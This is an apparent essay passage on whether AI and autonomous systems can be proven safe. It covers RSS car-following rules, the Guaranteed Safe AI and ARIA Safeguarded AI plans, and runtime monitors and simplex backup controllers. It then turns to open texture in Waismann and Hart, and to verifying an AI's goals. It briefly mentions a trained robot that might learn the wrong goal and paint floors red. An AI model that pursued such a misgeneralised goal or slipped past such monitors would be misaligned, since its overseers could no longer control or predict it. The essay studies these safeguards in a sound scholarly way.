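Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit. If that limit is 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 45 metres. A rear car that started 83 metres behind and behaved as badly as the rule allows would hit it at about 34 km/h.

They could choose a higher limit, but the gap would then have to be longer. If B is infinite, the last term of the formula vanishes and the gap has to be about 139 metres. The rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to choose reasonable values.

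The limits also apply to the rear car. On ice, it may be unable to brake at 4 m/s², in which case 83 metres isn't enough even if the front car behaves as expected. RSS allows different values for wet or icy roads, but a person or system has to recognize that the road is icy.

The formula describes only cars in a lane, so no value of B makes it cover a pedestrian who steps between the two cars. RSS has separate rules for pedestrians, with their own assumptions. For example, someone standing on a residential street might be assumed to take half a second to respond and then stop, accelerating and braking at no more than 2 m/s². She could move up to 50 centimetres before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her.

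When a pedestrian has a red light at a crossing, RSS lets the car assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car may hit her, but under the rules it isn't responsible. RSS therefore aims to guarantee only that the car doesn't cause a collision. No rule could guarantee that the car is never in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from driving into it.

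*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a LessWrong post, presents RSS as an example of provable safety in the physical world. In its original wording of this guarantee, if everyone obeyed the rules, cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. After readers objected, the author replaced "have" with "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road, meteors and lightning strikes.

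The exceptions in the post are reasonable, but people found them by thinking of cases outside the proof's assumptions one by one, not by deriving them from the proof. Nothing indicates that they thought of every such case.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar guarantees for advanced AI. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can examine.

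For the two cars, the world model consists of the laws of motion and the limits on braking and acceleration. The specification is that the cars never touch, and the verifier is KeYmaera X. In more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or in some cases an estimate that becomes correct with enough computation.

The AI could remain a black box because the verifier can check its outputs instead, much as Omohundro wants infrastructure to check requests from AI systems.

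Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest that a world model should instead allow a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should check all of them. RSS already treats the driver of the front car this way, allowing her to do anything within the limits rather than predicting when she will brake.

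### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the post that prompted Omohundro's comments about proofs of safety, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the dangers of AI are in the physical world. He thinks proofs can at best provide guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that its software was free of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a broken transistor wouldn't stop the software.

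Dickson also thinks the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, we would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Minds are no easier to model, since whether a chatbot's answer misleads people depends on who reads it and what they do with it, which its developers can't know in advance.

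His first objection is correct, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to a world model. Whether the second holds depends on what we want to prove. Predicting what an arbitrary virus does to a body may be hopeless, but one of the paper's more modest goals is a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That proof requires a description of the machine and of those pathogens, but not a simulation of a patient.

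The narrower guarantee covers every order the machine could receive, but it still depends on a list. If the specification names 100 pathogens, a machine that satisfies it may still produce one that isn't on the list. Its makers could instead allow only sequences that experts have good reason to consider harmless. The machine would then reject unknown pathogens, but also many useful sequences that nobody has assessed. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* recommends this kind of tradeoff, and Omohundro also accepts it.

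Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the worry that the world is too complex to model. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The guarantee therefore weakens as n grows, just as the small risks Yudkowsky describes accumulate. The calculation is correct, but it needs a value for ε, which a proof about the model can't supply. An engineer could estimate ε from past errors, but the estimate may be far too low if something unprecedented happens.

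They also argue that an AI would need to predict the world well to carry out a dangerous plan, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This isn't convincing, because an attacker can succeed with a less complete model than a guarantee requires. The attacker needs only one plan that works and can change it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every harmful outcome.

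Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and it is an advantage over an informal argument, because people can examine a written limit of 8 m/s² and disagree with it. But making assumptions explicit gives us no reason to think they are true, and any assumptions that the model's builders leave out stay implicit.

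### Whether anyone can prove safety in an open world

In a comment on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich wrote that "safety in an open world cannot be proved." An open world here is one where new kinds of things can appear. He mentions toddlers, deer, kangaroos and new types of personal transport, which a car might have to deal with.

Dietterich argues that a self-driving car must detect that something is new before it can respond to it carefully. The car's perception system turns camera images into an internal description, which must distinguish the unfamiliar from the familiar. If a new kind of scooter has the same description as a parked bicycle, no later calculation can tell them apart. He thinks nobody can guarantee that such descriptions will always make the necessary distinctions.

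Dietterich says that a proof would need perfect knowledge of this kind of uncertainty, but a cautious system needs less. It could safely mistake familiar things for new ones, as long as it never mistook new things for familiar ones. A car that treated everything as new would meet this condition, but it might never drive anywhere. Dietterich's point still holds for a car that people would want to use, because nobody has shown how to keep such a car from mistaking objects that don't exist yet for familiar ones.

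The post's author agreed with Dietterich about open worlds in general, but defended the narrower goal of a car that doesn't cause accidents. Dietterich then suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that depends on stated assumptions, so that researchers could measure progress by how far they reduce those assumptions. The author added the phrase to the post's title.

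### How wide the model has to be

Nora Ammann, who contributed to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, answers Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model needs to be accurate but not exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. The model needs to be a sound overapproximation of what can really happen.

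This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation. The model can also allow a range of starting conditions, which removes the need to measure them completely, another of Dickson's requirements.

An overapproximation can cover events that nobody imagined. Suppose the car in front hits a fallen tree and stops dead. The gap of 83 metres may be too small, because the car stops faster than any driver could brake. The gap of 139 metres is enough, because it allows for the front car stopping instantly. The designers only had to allow for the sudden stop, without foreseeing the trees, sinkholes or lorry collisions that could cause it.

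But somebody has to make sure that the model allows for enough possibilities. We can prove that an interval analysis includes every run of a program, because the program's text determines what the runs can be. Traffic has no such text to check the model against, so we could miss a case such as a car that comes loose from a transporter and rolls backwards towards us, when even 139 metres may not be enough.

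Dalrymple and colleagues hope that researchers could eventually prove some world models sound relative to the laws of physics. A proof about a machine with known parts would then need considerably fewer assumptions. But they admit that even perfect physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that people have to discover by observation.

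The people who build and inspect the model have to rely on evidence to ensure that it is wide enough. They can easily question an assumption that is written down, such as the limit on braking, but it is harder to notice something the model leaves out. For example, a model that includes only two cars contains no false statement about pedestrians for an inspector to find. The inspector has to look at a street, or remember one, to notice that pedestrians are missing.

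Ammann mentions a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned in a simulation. Its designers modeled the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. This model was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but as Ammann acknowledges, the simplification has no certified limit on its error. The robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, which Dickson needn't deny, but it isn't evidence that anyone can show them to be sound.

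### Monitors and backup controllers

In case the model is wrong, Ammann recommends a runtime monitor, a program that compares what happens with what the model allows. If the two disagree, control passes to a more cautious backup system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that simply switching off the main controller can be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so the backup has to bring the machine to a safe state.

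A monitor could help if the front car brakes at 10 m/s². The rear car would detect that the front car had exceeded the limit, and could brake at 8 m/s² instead of the minimum of 4. Even if it accelerated for half a second before responding, it would stop after about 77 metres, roughly 50 metres short of the car in front.

The monitor wouldn't help if a pedestrian stepped out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 71 metres to stop from that speed. The monitor might detect at once that something had gone wrong, but no safe action would be left.

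A monitor must also be able to detect a departure from the model. At Thule, a program that checked the echoes against the expected pattern for missiles would have found nothing unusual. The officers had doubts because they knew things the radar couldn't measure, such as where Khrushchev was. A monitor that misses the same things as the model can't replace that knowledge.

Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, a design that deals with part of the timing problem. A powerful but untrusted controller runs the machine as long as a simple backup could still bring it to safety after the next step or two. The backup takes over before any action that would make this impossible. The invariant is that the backup can always recover. The proof covers any controller, including a neural network that nobody understands, because it uses only what the backup can do.

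However, to know whether the backup can recover, we need a model of what may happen in the meantime. Looking two steps ahead requires much less foresight than looking a year ahead, and a monitor can detect some errors before they become dangerous. These methods can tolerate many wrong assumptions, but designers still have to predict correctly how quickly things can go wrong and what the sensors will register when they do.

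### A programme to build such systems

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme to test this approach. Dalrymple (2024) sets out the plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The central idea is a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks what another AI would do in the real world and keeps it within agreed limits.

The plan divides the work into three areas. In the first, researchers are to develop a proof checker and a language in which experts on subjects such as power grids can write models and specifications. In the second, they are to use advanced AI to help build the models and to train controllers that a verifier can check. The third area is practical use. By the end, Dalrymple wants at least one convincing demonstration in a narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing supply chains, where the system is safer and performs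 better than current methods.

These are sensible fields to start with, because engineers already know a lot about what can happen in a power grid and can measure much of it while the grid is running. Success there would counter the claim that such guarantees are impractical for physical systems. It would be weaker evidence about an AI that talks to millions of people, because nobody has comparable limits on what can happen in those conversations.

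The revised plan also no longer requires proven limits on the probability of harm. Developers can instead use estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, if they combine these with training against deliberate attacks. This change brings the plan closer to what Dickson considers realistic, but it weakens the guarantee.

Dalrymple wants these guarantees to cover an infinite family of "plausible" starting conditions. A proof can cover infinitely many conditions, but it can't establish which ones are plausible. Under his plan, AI systems may help write the models, but teams of people have to inspect them before anyone relies on the result.

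## Whether a property keeps its meaning in cases nobody imagined

A perfect model of a power grid would predict every blackout, but people would still have to decide which blackouts count as harm. So a sceptic can accept that a proof covers every case and still ask whether the proven property means anything in a case nobody imagined.

### Lists, exact criteria and ordinary words

People can specify a property by listing the things that have it, or by giving a criterion, a test that anyone can apply to a new case. Suppose a park sign bans "cars, buses and motorcycles". When somebody invents the electric scooter, the list gives a definite answer, which is that scooters are allowed. But nobody decided this, because the people who wrote the list had never heard of scooters.

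A criterion can do better. Suppose an operating system gives a program the memory addresses from 1,000,000 to 1,999,999, and the specification is that the program never writes outside its memory. Every write has an address a, and the program may make the write exactly if

1,000,000 ≤ a ≤ 1,999,999

A write to address 2,000,000 breaks the rule whether it comes from a bug, an attacker or a kind of program nobody has invented yet. The engineers who chose the rule didn't have to imagine any of these cases, just as 7,919 is odd whether or not anyone has thought of it.

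An exact criterion can keep a definite meaning in a case nobody foresaw and still fail to serve its purpose. In the attack by Kim and colleagues, a program flips bits in neighbouring memory just by reading its own. It never writes to a forbidden address, so it satisfies the criterion, even though it does the sort of damage the engineers wanted to prevent.

"Does no harm" is a criterion too, but it uses ordinary words. If a medical assistant tells a patient a painful truth, or a trading program bankrupts a rival firm by offering lower prices, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it did harm.

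### Waismann's cat

Friedrich Waismann, a former member of the Vienna Circle, named this problem "open texture" in "Verifiability" (1945). He was arguing against the view that a statement has meaning only if observation can conclusively verify it. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) quote his best-known example in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. Someone says there is a cat next door, goes to look, and finds an animal that purrs when she strokes it. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Waismann asks whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

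He called this feature of words open texture. Shapiro and Roberts say a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the term nor the other facts determine whether the term applies. Complete knowledge of the giant creature's biology wouldn't settle whether it is a cat, because the difficulty is in the word "cat".

Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can fix that by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. "Mother", an example from Simon Blackburn, wasn't vague in this way. For most of history the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, so nobody had to decide which role made her the mother. Once medicine allowed two women to share these roles, it was no longer settled whether the word applied to either. Legislators could have defined a mother long before as the woman who gives birth,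 but that definition would have covered the new case only by accident.

Margalit, in *Open Texture*, summarizes Waismann's reason for open texture as our inability to foresee every situation in which we might apply a term. That can't be the whole reason, because nobody can foresee every whole number either, yet whether a number is "even" is always settled. Dividing by 2 is a test that works for every whole number, and "cat" has no such test. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) also argues that unforeseen events are only part of the explanation and that the rest lies in the concepts themselves. Waismann limited his claim to most empirical concepts, so it doesn't undermine proofs about even numbers or memory addresses.

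Many philosophers think science can supply the missing test for some empirical words. Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, 79, which seems to settle his case, since the substance is gold if its atoms have 79 protons. On this view, "gold" always referred to whatever nature the samples had in common, and chemists later discovered what that was.

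Shapiro and Roberts take no position on this view, but they point out that people classify things for different purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Even if atomic number determines what gold is, no science has an equivalent for harm.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not clearly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. In his cat example, he asks both whether stroking the animal makes him certain that it is a cat, which is a question about evidence, and what to call it after it has grown, which is a question about the word. Anyone who wants a guarantee has to keep these questions apart, because better sensors can provide more evidence but can't settle what a word means.

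### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that general words must have a core of settled meaning, or people couldn't communicate with them, but that they also have a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

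A bicycle is in the penumbra because it carries a person on wheels but has no engine and makes little noise. An official could try to decide whether it counts as a vehicle by finding what all the vehicles in past cases had in common. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020), a set of teaching notes, explains how this can go wrong. If the past vehicles all moved on land, had four wheels and could carry a person, an official who made these features the test would let helicopters land in the park and keep wheelchairs out. The past cases fit many different tests, just as the games the counter player watched fit two different rules.

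In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained why even careful legislators leave such gaps. Legislators don't know what combinations of circumstances will arise, so they haven't decided what they want in all of them. A town council that bans cars from a park has decided that quiet there matters more than drivers' convenience. It hasn't decided whether quiet also matters more than a child's fun in an electric toy car, because it never compared the two. Hart called the first handicap ignorance of fact and the second indeterminacy of aim.

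An ambulance that enters the park for a man who has had a heart attack presents a different problem. It is certainly a vehicle, so the rule applies, but applying it would be terrible. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, mentions a much older case, in which a law forbids drawing blood in the streets and a surgeon performs an emergency operation there. He distinguishes such cases from J. L. Austin's example of a goldfinch that suddenly explodes. We wouldn't know what to call the goldfinch, whereas in the surgeon's case we know what the law's words mean but don't like the result.

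Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that words alone never settle whether a rule applies. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park would keep out a working army truck from the Second World War that local patriots wanted to put on a pedestal as a memorial. Fuller argued that we can't tell without knowing what the rule is for. He thought this was true even of ordinary cars, which we exclude without hesitation only because they would have to stay out whether the rule was meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot.

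Schauer replies that the example works only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. The word must therefore have a meaning before anyone asks about the rule's purpose. Schauer admits that some people might doubt whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, so he prefers another of Fuller's examples. A rule forbids sleeping in a railway station, and a passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. falls asleep on a bench. He is undoubtedly asleep, though the rule's makers were thinking of people who settle in for the night.

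### What an unsettled case does to a guarantee

A rule can keep its meaning in cases its authors didn't imagine, and none of these examples shows otherwise. A park rule from 1958 covers this year's cars without amendment. As Schauer says, people understand sentences they have never heard before, which they couldn't do if words had meaning only on particular occasions. The rules also clearly apply to the ambulance and the sleeping passenger, even where that is unwelcome. The meaning is unsettled only for something like the bicycle or the toy car, and people can settle it. According to Shapiro and Roberts, they may simply decide, let a word have two senses, or invent new terms such as "gestational mother".

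But even an unsettled meaning is a serious obstacle to a proof. Suppose a company wants to prove that its automatic gate never lets a vehicle into the park. It can't do this for toy cars until somebody decides whether they are vehicles. The company could replace "vehicle" with an exact criterion, such as "any motorized object heavier than 50 kilograms", and prove that the gate stops every such object if its sensors work. The gate would then also stop ambulances and many electric wheelchairs. Hart warned against fixing a rule's meaning this way, because it settles future cases "in the dark".

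The company could instead make the gate stop everything that anyone might reasonably call a vehicle. This would be a sound overapproximation of the word's meaning, so the guarantee would hold however people later settled the debatable cases. But the gate would keep out bicycles, toy cars and perhaps prams, and the engineers would still have to foresee how broadly people might use the word.

Hart held that legal rules are always open to new exceptions, which nobody can list beforehand. Schauer answers that a legal system can be right to apply rules rigidly and accept some bad results, because the alternative is to let judges and police officers rewrite rules when they may be wrong about what is best. Engineers face a similar choice, because they can no longer prove that a controller follows a rule if it may break the rule whenever it calculates that this would be better.

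Hart's account also helps explain why some properties are easier to specify than others. Legislators can forbid killing outright, because few things outweigh a person's life and they can name the main exceptions, such as self-defence. They can't do the same for carelessness, because they can't foresee what every precaution will require people to give up. Stopping to look for traffic is usually a minor inconvenience, but the delay may do great harm if somebody in the car is bleeding to death. Hart therefore concluded that our aim of protecting people from harm is indeterminate until we encounter particular cases. If he is right, "does no harm" is one of the hardest specifications to settle in advance.

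### Deep Blue and criteria about consequences

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the makers of a general AI will need a specification of this kind. An engineer who designs a toaster imagines bread and how heat will affect it, but doesn't imagine a cloth, so putting one in the toaster may start a fire. The designers of a nuclear reactor imagine valves and computers that might fail, and they make sure that none of these failures leads to disaster. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't think imagining cases in advance can work for a system that acts in thousands of different situations, including some that no human has ever encountered.

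The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't store a move for every position because there are far too many. If they had chosen the moves themselves, the computer would have played no better than they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They had to give up predicting its moves, but they had good reason to expect that those moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this criterion "non-local" because it concerns the distant consequences of a move rather than the move itself.

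They propose a similar criterion for a general AI, that its actions should not have consequences that harm humans. A toaster can't be designed to meet this criterion because it can't predict consequences. To meet it, the AI has to predict them itself. Its makers then can't verify that it behaves safely in every situation, so they have to verify what it is trying to do.

Someone might vouch for an AI's safety without being able to predict what it will do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this person to an engineer who has no idea how her aeroplane will fly, or even whether it will flap its wings, but assures everyone that the design is very safe. They admit that this sounds bad, but they don't see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general intelligence that works on unforeseen problems. They say the guarantee would need a procedure that never declares an unsafe AI safe, because without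 one, the engineer is only hoping.

A guarantee doesn't require predicting each action, as the winning strategy for the counter game proves. But the rules of chess define checkmate exactly, even for positions no player has ever reached, and "harmful to humans" has no such definition. A chess program can't win by finding a position where checkmate is debatable, whereas an inventive AI may well find actions that nobody has classified as harmful or harmless. If the criterion is about consequences, the designers don't have to foresee those actions, but somebody still has to settle what counts as harm.

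### Knowing the destination but not the turns

Yudkowsky gives an everyday example of the same kind of knowledge in *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. At each junction he can't tell which way the friend will go, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if they had started from another part of the city and made different turns.

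Yudkowsky's prediction is unusual because he can predict his friend's destination but not the steps on the way. Astronomers work out where the planets will be by calculating their movements step by step. Sometimes a shortcut makes this unnecessary. If a coin starts with heads showing and turns over once a minute, we can tell that it will show heads after 100 minutes without going through every turn. But the same shortcut also predicts what the coin will show at each minute before then.

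Someone who trusts a friend to drive him to the airport has to believe that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the city. He bases these beliefs on evidence, and any of them could be false. The friend might have confused two airports, or an accident might block the road. People sensibly rely on such judgements all the time, but the judgements are not proofs. Deep Blue's programmers had the same kind of confidence in it, and Kasparov won one of the six games in the 1997 match.

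In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of an AI smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. Like MIRI, he reasons that anyone who could would be as smart as the AI. He accepts that people can often predict the overall result, but concludes that unpredictability means "100% safe AI" will never be possible.

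A formal guarantee doesn't require foreseeing every case, because it concerns something that all the possible actions have in common. It holds whichever action the AI chooses. In chess, for example, a bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one, because a diagonal move always ends on a square of the same colour. This is true of every game, however clever the players are.

### Deutsch on knowledge that nobody has yet

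In a talk in Oxford in March 2011, the physicist David Deutsch argued that science can't predict anything that will depend on the growth of knowledge. Since we don't know what ideas people will have, we don't know what options those ideas will give them or what will result. He thought that even assigning probabilities to such events was a mistake. One failed prediction he cited was Thomas Malthus's claim that population would outgrow the food supply.

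Deutsch draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who gave a good reason to accept part of this. Anyone who could predict today exactly what scientists will discover next year would already have made the discovery.

In an online discussion of Deutsch's view, one participant answered that we can know Kasparov will beat us at chess without knowing his moves, so we might also know that a very intelligent machine will succeed without knowing how. A defender of Deutsch replied that chess programs don't create any knowledge. He conceded that human players do, and that people can predict the effects of small amounts of new knowledge in a narrow field. For example, a writer can predict that she will finish a book before working out the whole plot. The first participant objected that even this prediction can fail, since writers sometimes abandon a book or find that it has turned into a different genre.

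By conceding this, the defender gives up the claim that new knowledge always makes prediction impossible. The remaining disagreement is about which predictions are reliable, and people can settle that only by looking at evidence. Some results also don't depend on what anyone discovers, such as the fact that a chess bishop stays on squares of one colour however much players learn about the game.

Another participant defended Malthus with an example from physics. If nothing can travel faster than light, the volume of space a civilization can reach grows at most as the cube of time. A population that keeps doubling at regular intervals will eventually outgrow that volume, whatever technology it invents. Deutsch's answer, which involved time slowing down for fast travellers, didn't convince the participant.

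The argument about doubling is a generic proof, since it covers every possible invention without describing any of them. But it assumes that nothing can travel faster than light, and physicists might discover that this is wrong. So Deutsch's point still applies to the assumptions behind a proof about the physical world.

### Whether anyone can know what a system is trying to do

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that finding out an AI's goals already requires predicting its behaviour, so we can't avoid the prediction by finding out the goals instead. They discuss this in terms of a utility function, which describes how strongly a system prefers one outcome to another, and consider what such a function might be.

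A utility function might just summarize what the system does. On this view, saying that rabbits want carrots just means that they tend to eat them. We would then have to know how the system behaves before we could know its utility function. Alternatively, the system might acquire a utility function in training, but then nobody can be sure which one. Suppose engineers train a robot to find a red square in a maze. Outside the maze, with access to red paint, it might start painting the ground because it learned to prefer red floors. Finally, engineers might build the utility function in. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that knowing it would then solve the problem, but they consider building one in a "technological fantasy" for the systems most likely to become generally intelligent.

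Their charge of circularity is too strong if all we want is well-founded confidence. What rabbits ate yesterday is evidence of what they will eat tomorrow, and Yudkowsky can likewise judge his friend by past behaviour. But the charge is a good objection to calling this verification. Deep Blue's programmers were better placed, because they wrote the rules it used to evaluate chess positions. Nobody writes such rules for a trained neural network. To verify its goals, researchers would have to find them in its parameters, and Gross and colleagues couldn't fully explain even networks that only pick the largest of four numbers.

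Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no simple procedure could predict whether a highly intelligent system will act safely. They assume that no intelligent system can know the result of its deliberation with certainty before it has deliberated. If such a procedure existed, the system could apply it to itself and know the result early, which would contradict that assumption.

The argument rests on a confusion between knowing a decision and knowing something about it. A chess player still deciding where to move her bishop already knows what colour the square will be. Similarly, a system could verify that none of its available actions will open a valve at high pressure, without determining which action it will choose. A guarantee therefore doesn't require a simple procedure for predicting the decision itself, even if the argument rules one out.

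### Contracts about things nobody can describe

Economists have a similar dispute about contracts. Suppose a company orders a part for a machine that nobody has designed yet. The company and its supplier can't describe the part, so it seems they can't write a proper contract for it. Economists call contracts with such gaps incomplete, and they usually attribute the gaps to the cost of describing, or even foreseeing, everything that might happen.

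Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this cost needn't matter. If both sides can say how likely they are to receive each possible payoff, they can do as well as if they had described every event in advance. The contract refers only to payoffs, and the parties add a description of the part once they know what it is.

They still need a way to make each other tell the truth. When the time comes, both will know what the part is worth to the buyer, but a court won't, so the buyer may be tempted to claim that it is worth less. Here is a simplified example of the kind of scheme that can prevent this. The part costs £4,000 to make and will be worth either £14,000 or £10,000 to the buyer, depending partly on how much research the seller does. To reward the research, the contract sets a price of £13,000 for the more valuable part and £9,000 for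 the other. It works like this:

- The buyer states the value. If he says £14,000, he pays £13,000.
- If he says £10,000 and the seller agrees, he pays £9,000.
- If the seller challenges him, he pays a fine of £5,000 and may then buy the part for £12,000. If he buys it, the seller receives his fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays a fine of £5,000, and both fines go to charity.

Suppose the part is worth £14,000 but the buyer says £10,000. If the seller challenges him, his best choice is to buy. He gains £2,000 on the purchase but has paid a fine of £5,000, so he is £3,000 worse off. The seller receives £17,000 instead of £9,000, so she will challenge him. If he had told the truth, he would have gained £1,000.

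If the part is worth only £10,000, the buyer won't pay £12,000 for it. The seller would lose £5,000 as well as the sale if she made a challenge, so she won't make one. Both sides therefore do best by being honest, and the contract doesn't need to describe the part in advance.

The scheme requires both sides to work out beforehand how each would respond to the other. Maskin and Tirole point out that economists who write about incomplete contracts already assume this ability. The parties also have to commit not to renegotiate, because renegotiation could let a lying buyer recover his fine. In our example, suppose the buyer lies about a part worth £14,000, the seller challenges him, and he then refuses to buy it for £12,000. Since the part is still worth £10,000 more to him than it costs to make, both would gain from a new agreement. If they share that gain equally, he pays £9,000 and gains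 £5,000, which exactly covers his fine.

He is therefore better off refusing than buying for £12,000. The seller also makes £5,000 from the new agreement but loses it to her own fine. If she had accepted the lie, she would have kept the £5,000, so she won't challenge him, and he can lie safely. Maskin and Tirole say their general result still holds with renegotiation if the parties are risk averse, meaning they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average.

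Other economists replied that complexity does matter when people can't rule out renegotiation. Ilya Segal, in *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999), and Oliver Hart and John Moore, in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), studied models in which any of many products might turn out to be the one the buyer needs. As the number of products grows, even the best contract becomes hardly better than no contract. Maskin, in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (2002), accepted that the theory of incomplete contracts had provided valuable insights but still disputed its foundations. Tirole (1999), in a survey of the field, discusses a tension between assuming that people are rational and assuming that writing contracts is costly. It is odd to suppose that people can't describe what might happen but can calculate what it will be worth to them.

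Of H. L. A. Hart's two handicaps, ignorance of fact does no damage under Maskin and Tirole's conditions, but only because the parties don't have the other, indeterminacy of aim. The buyer doesn't know what the part will be, but he knows it will be worth either £14,000 or £10,000 to him. The town council that had never thought about toy cars had no such figures for them. People who want an AI to do no harm are more like the council, because they often don't know how much they will mind a new kind of event until it happens.
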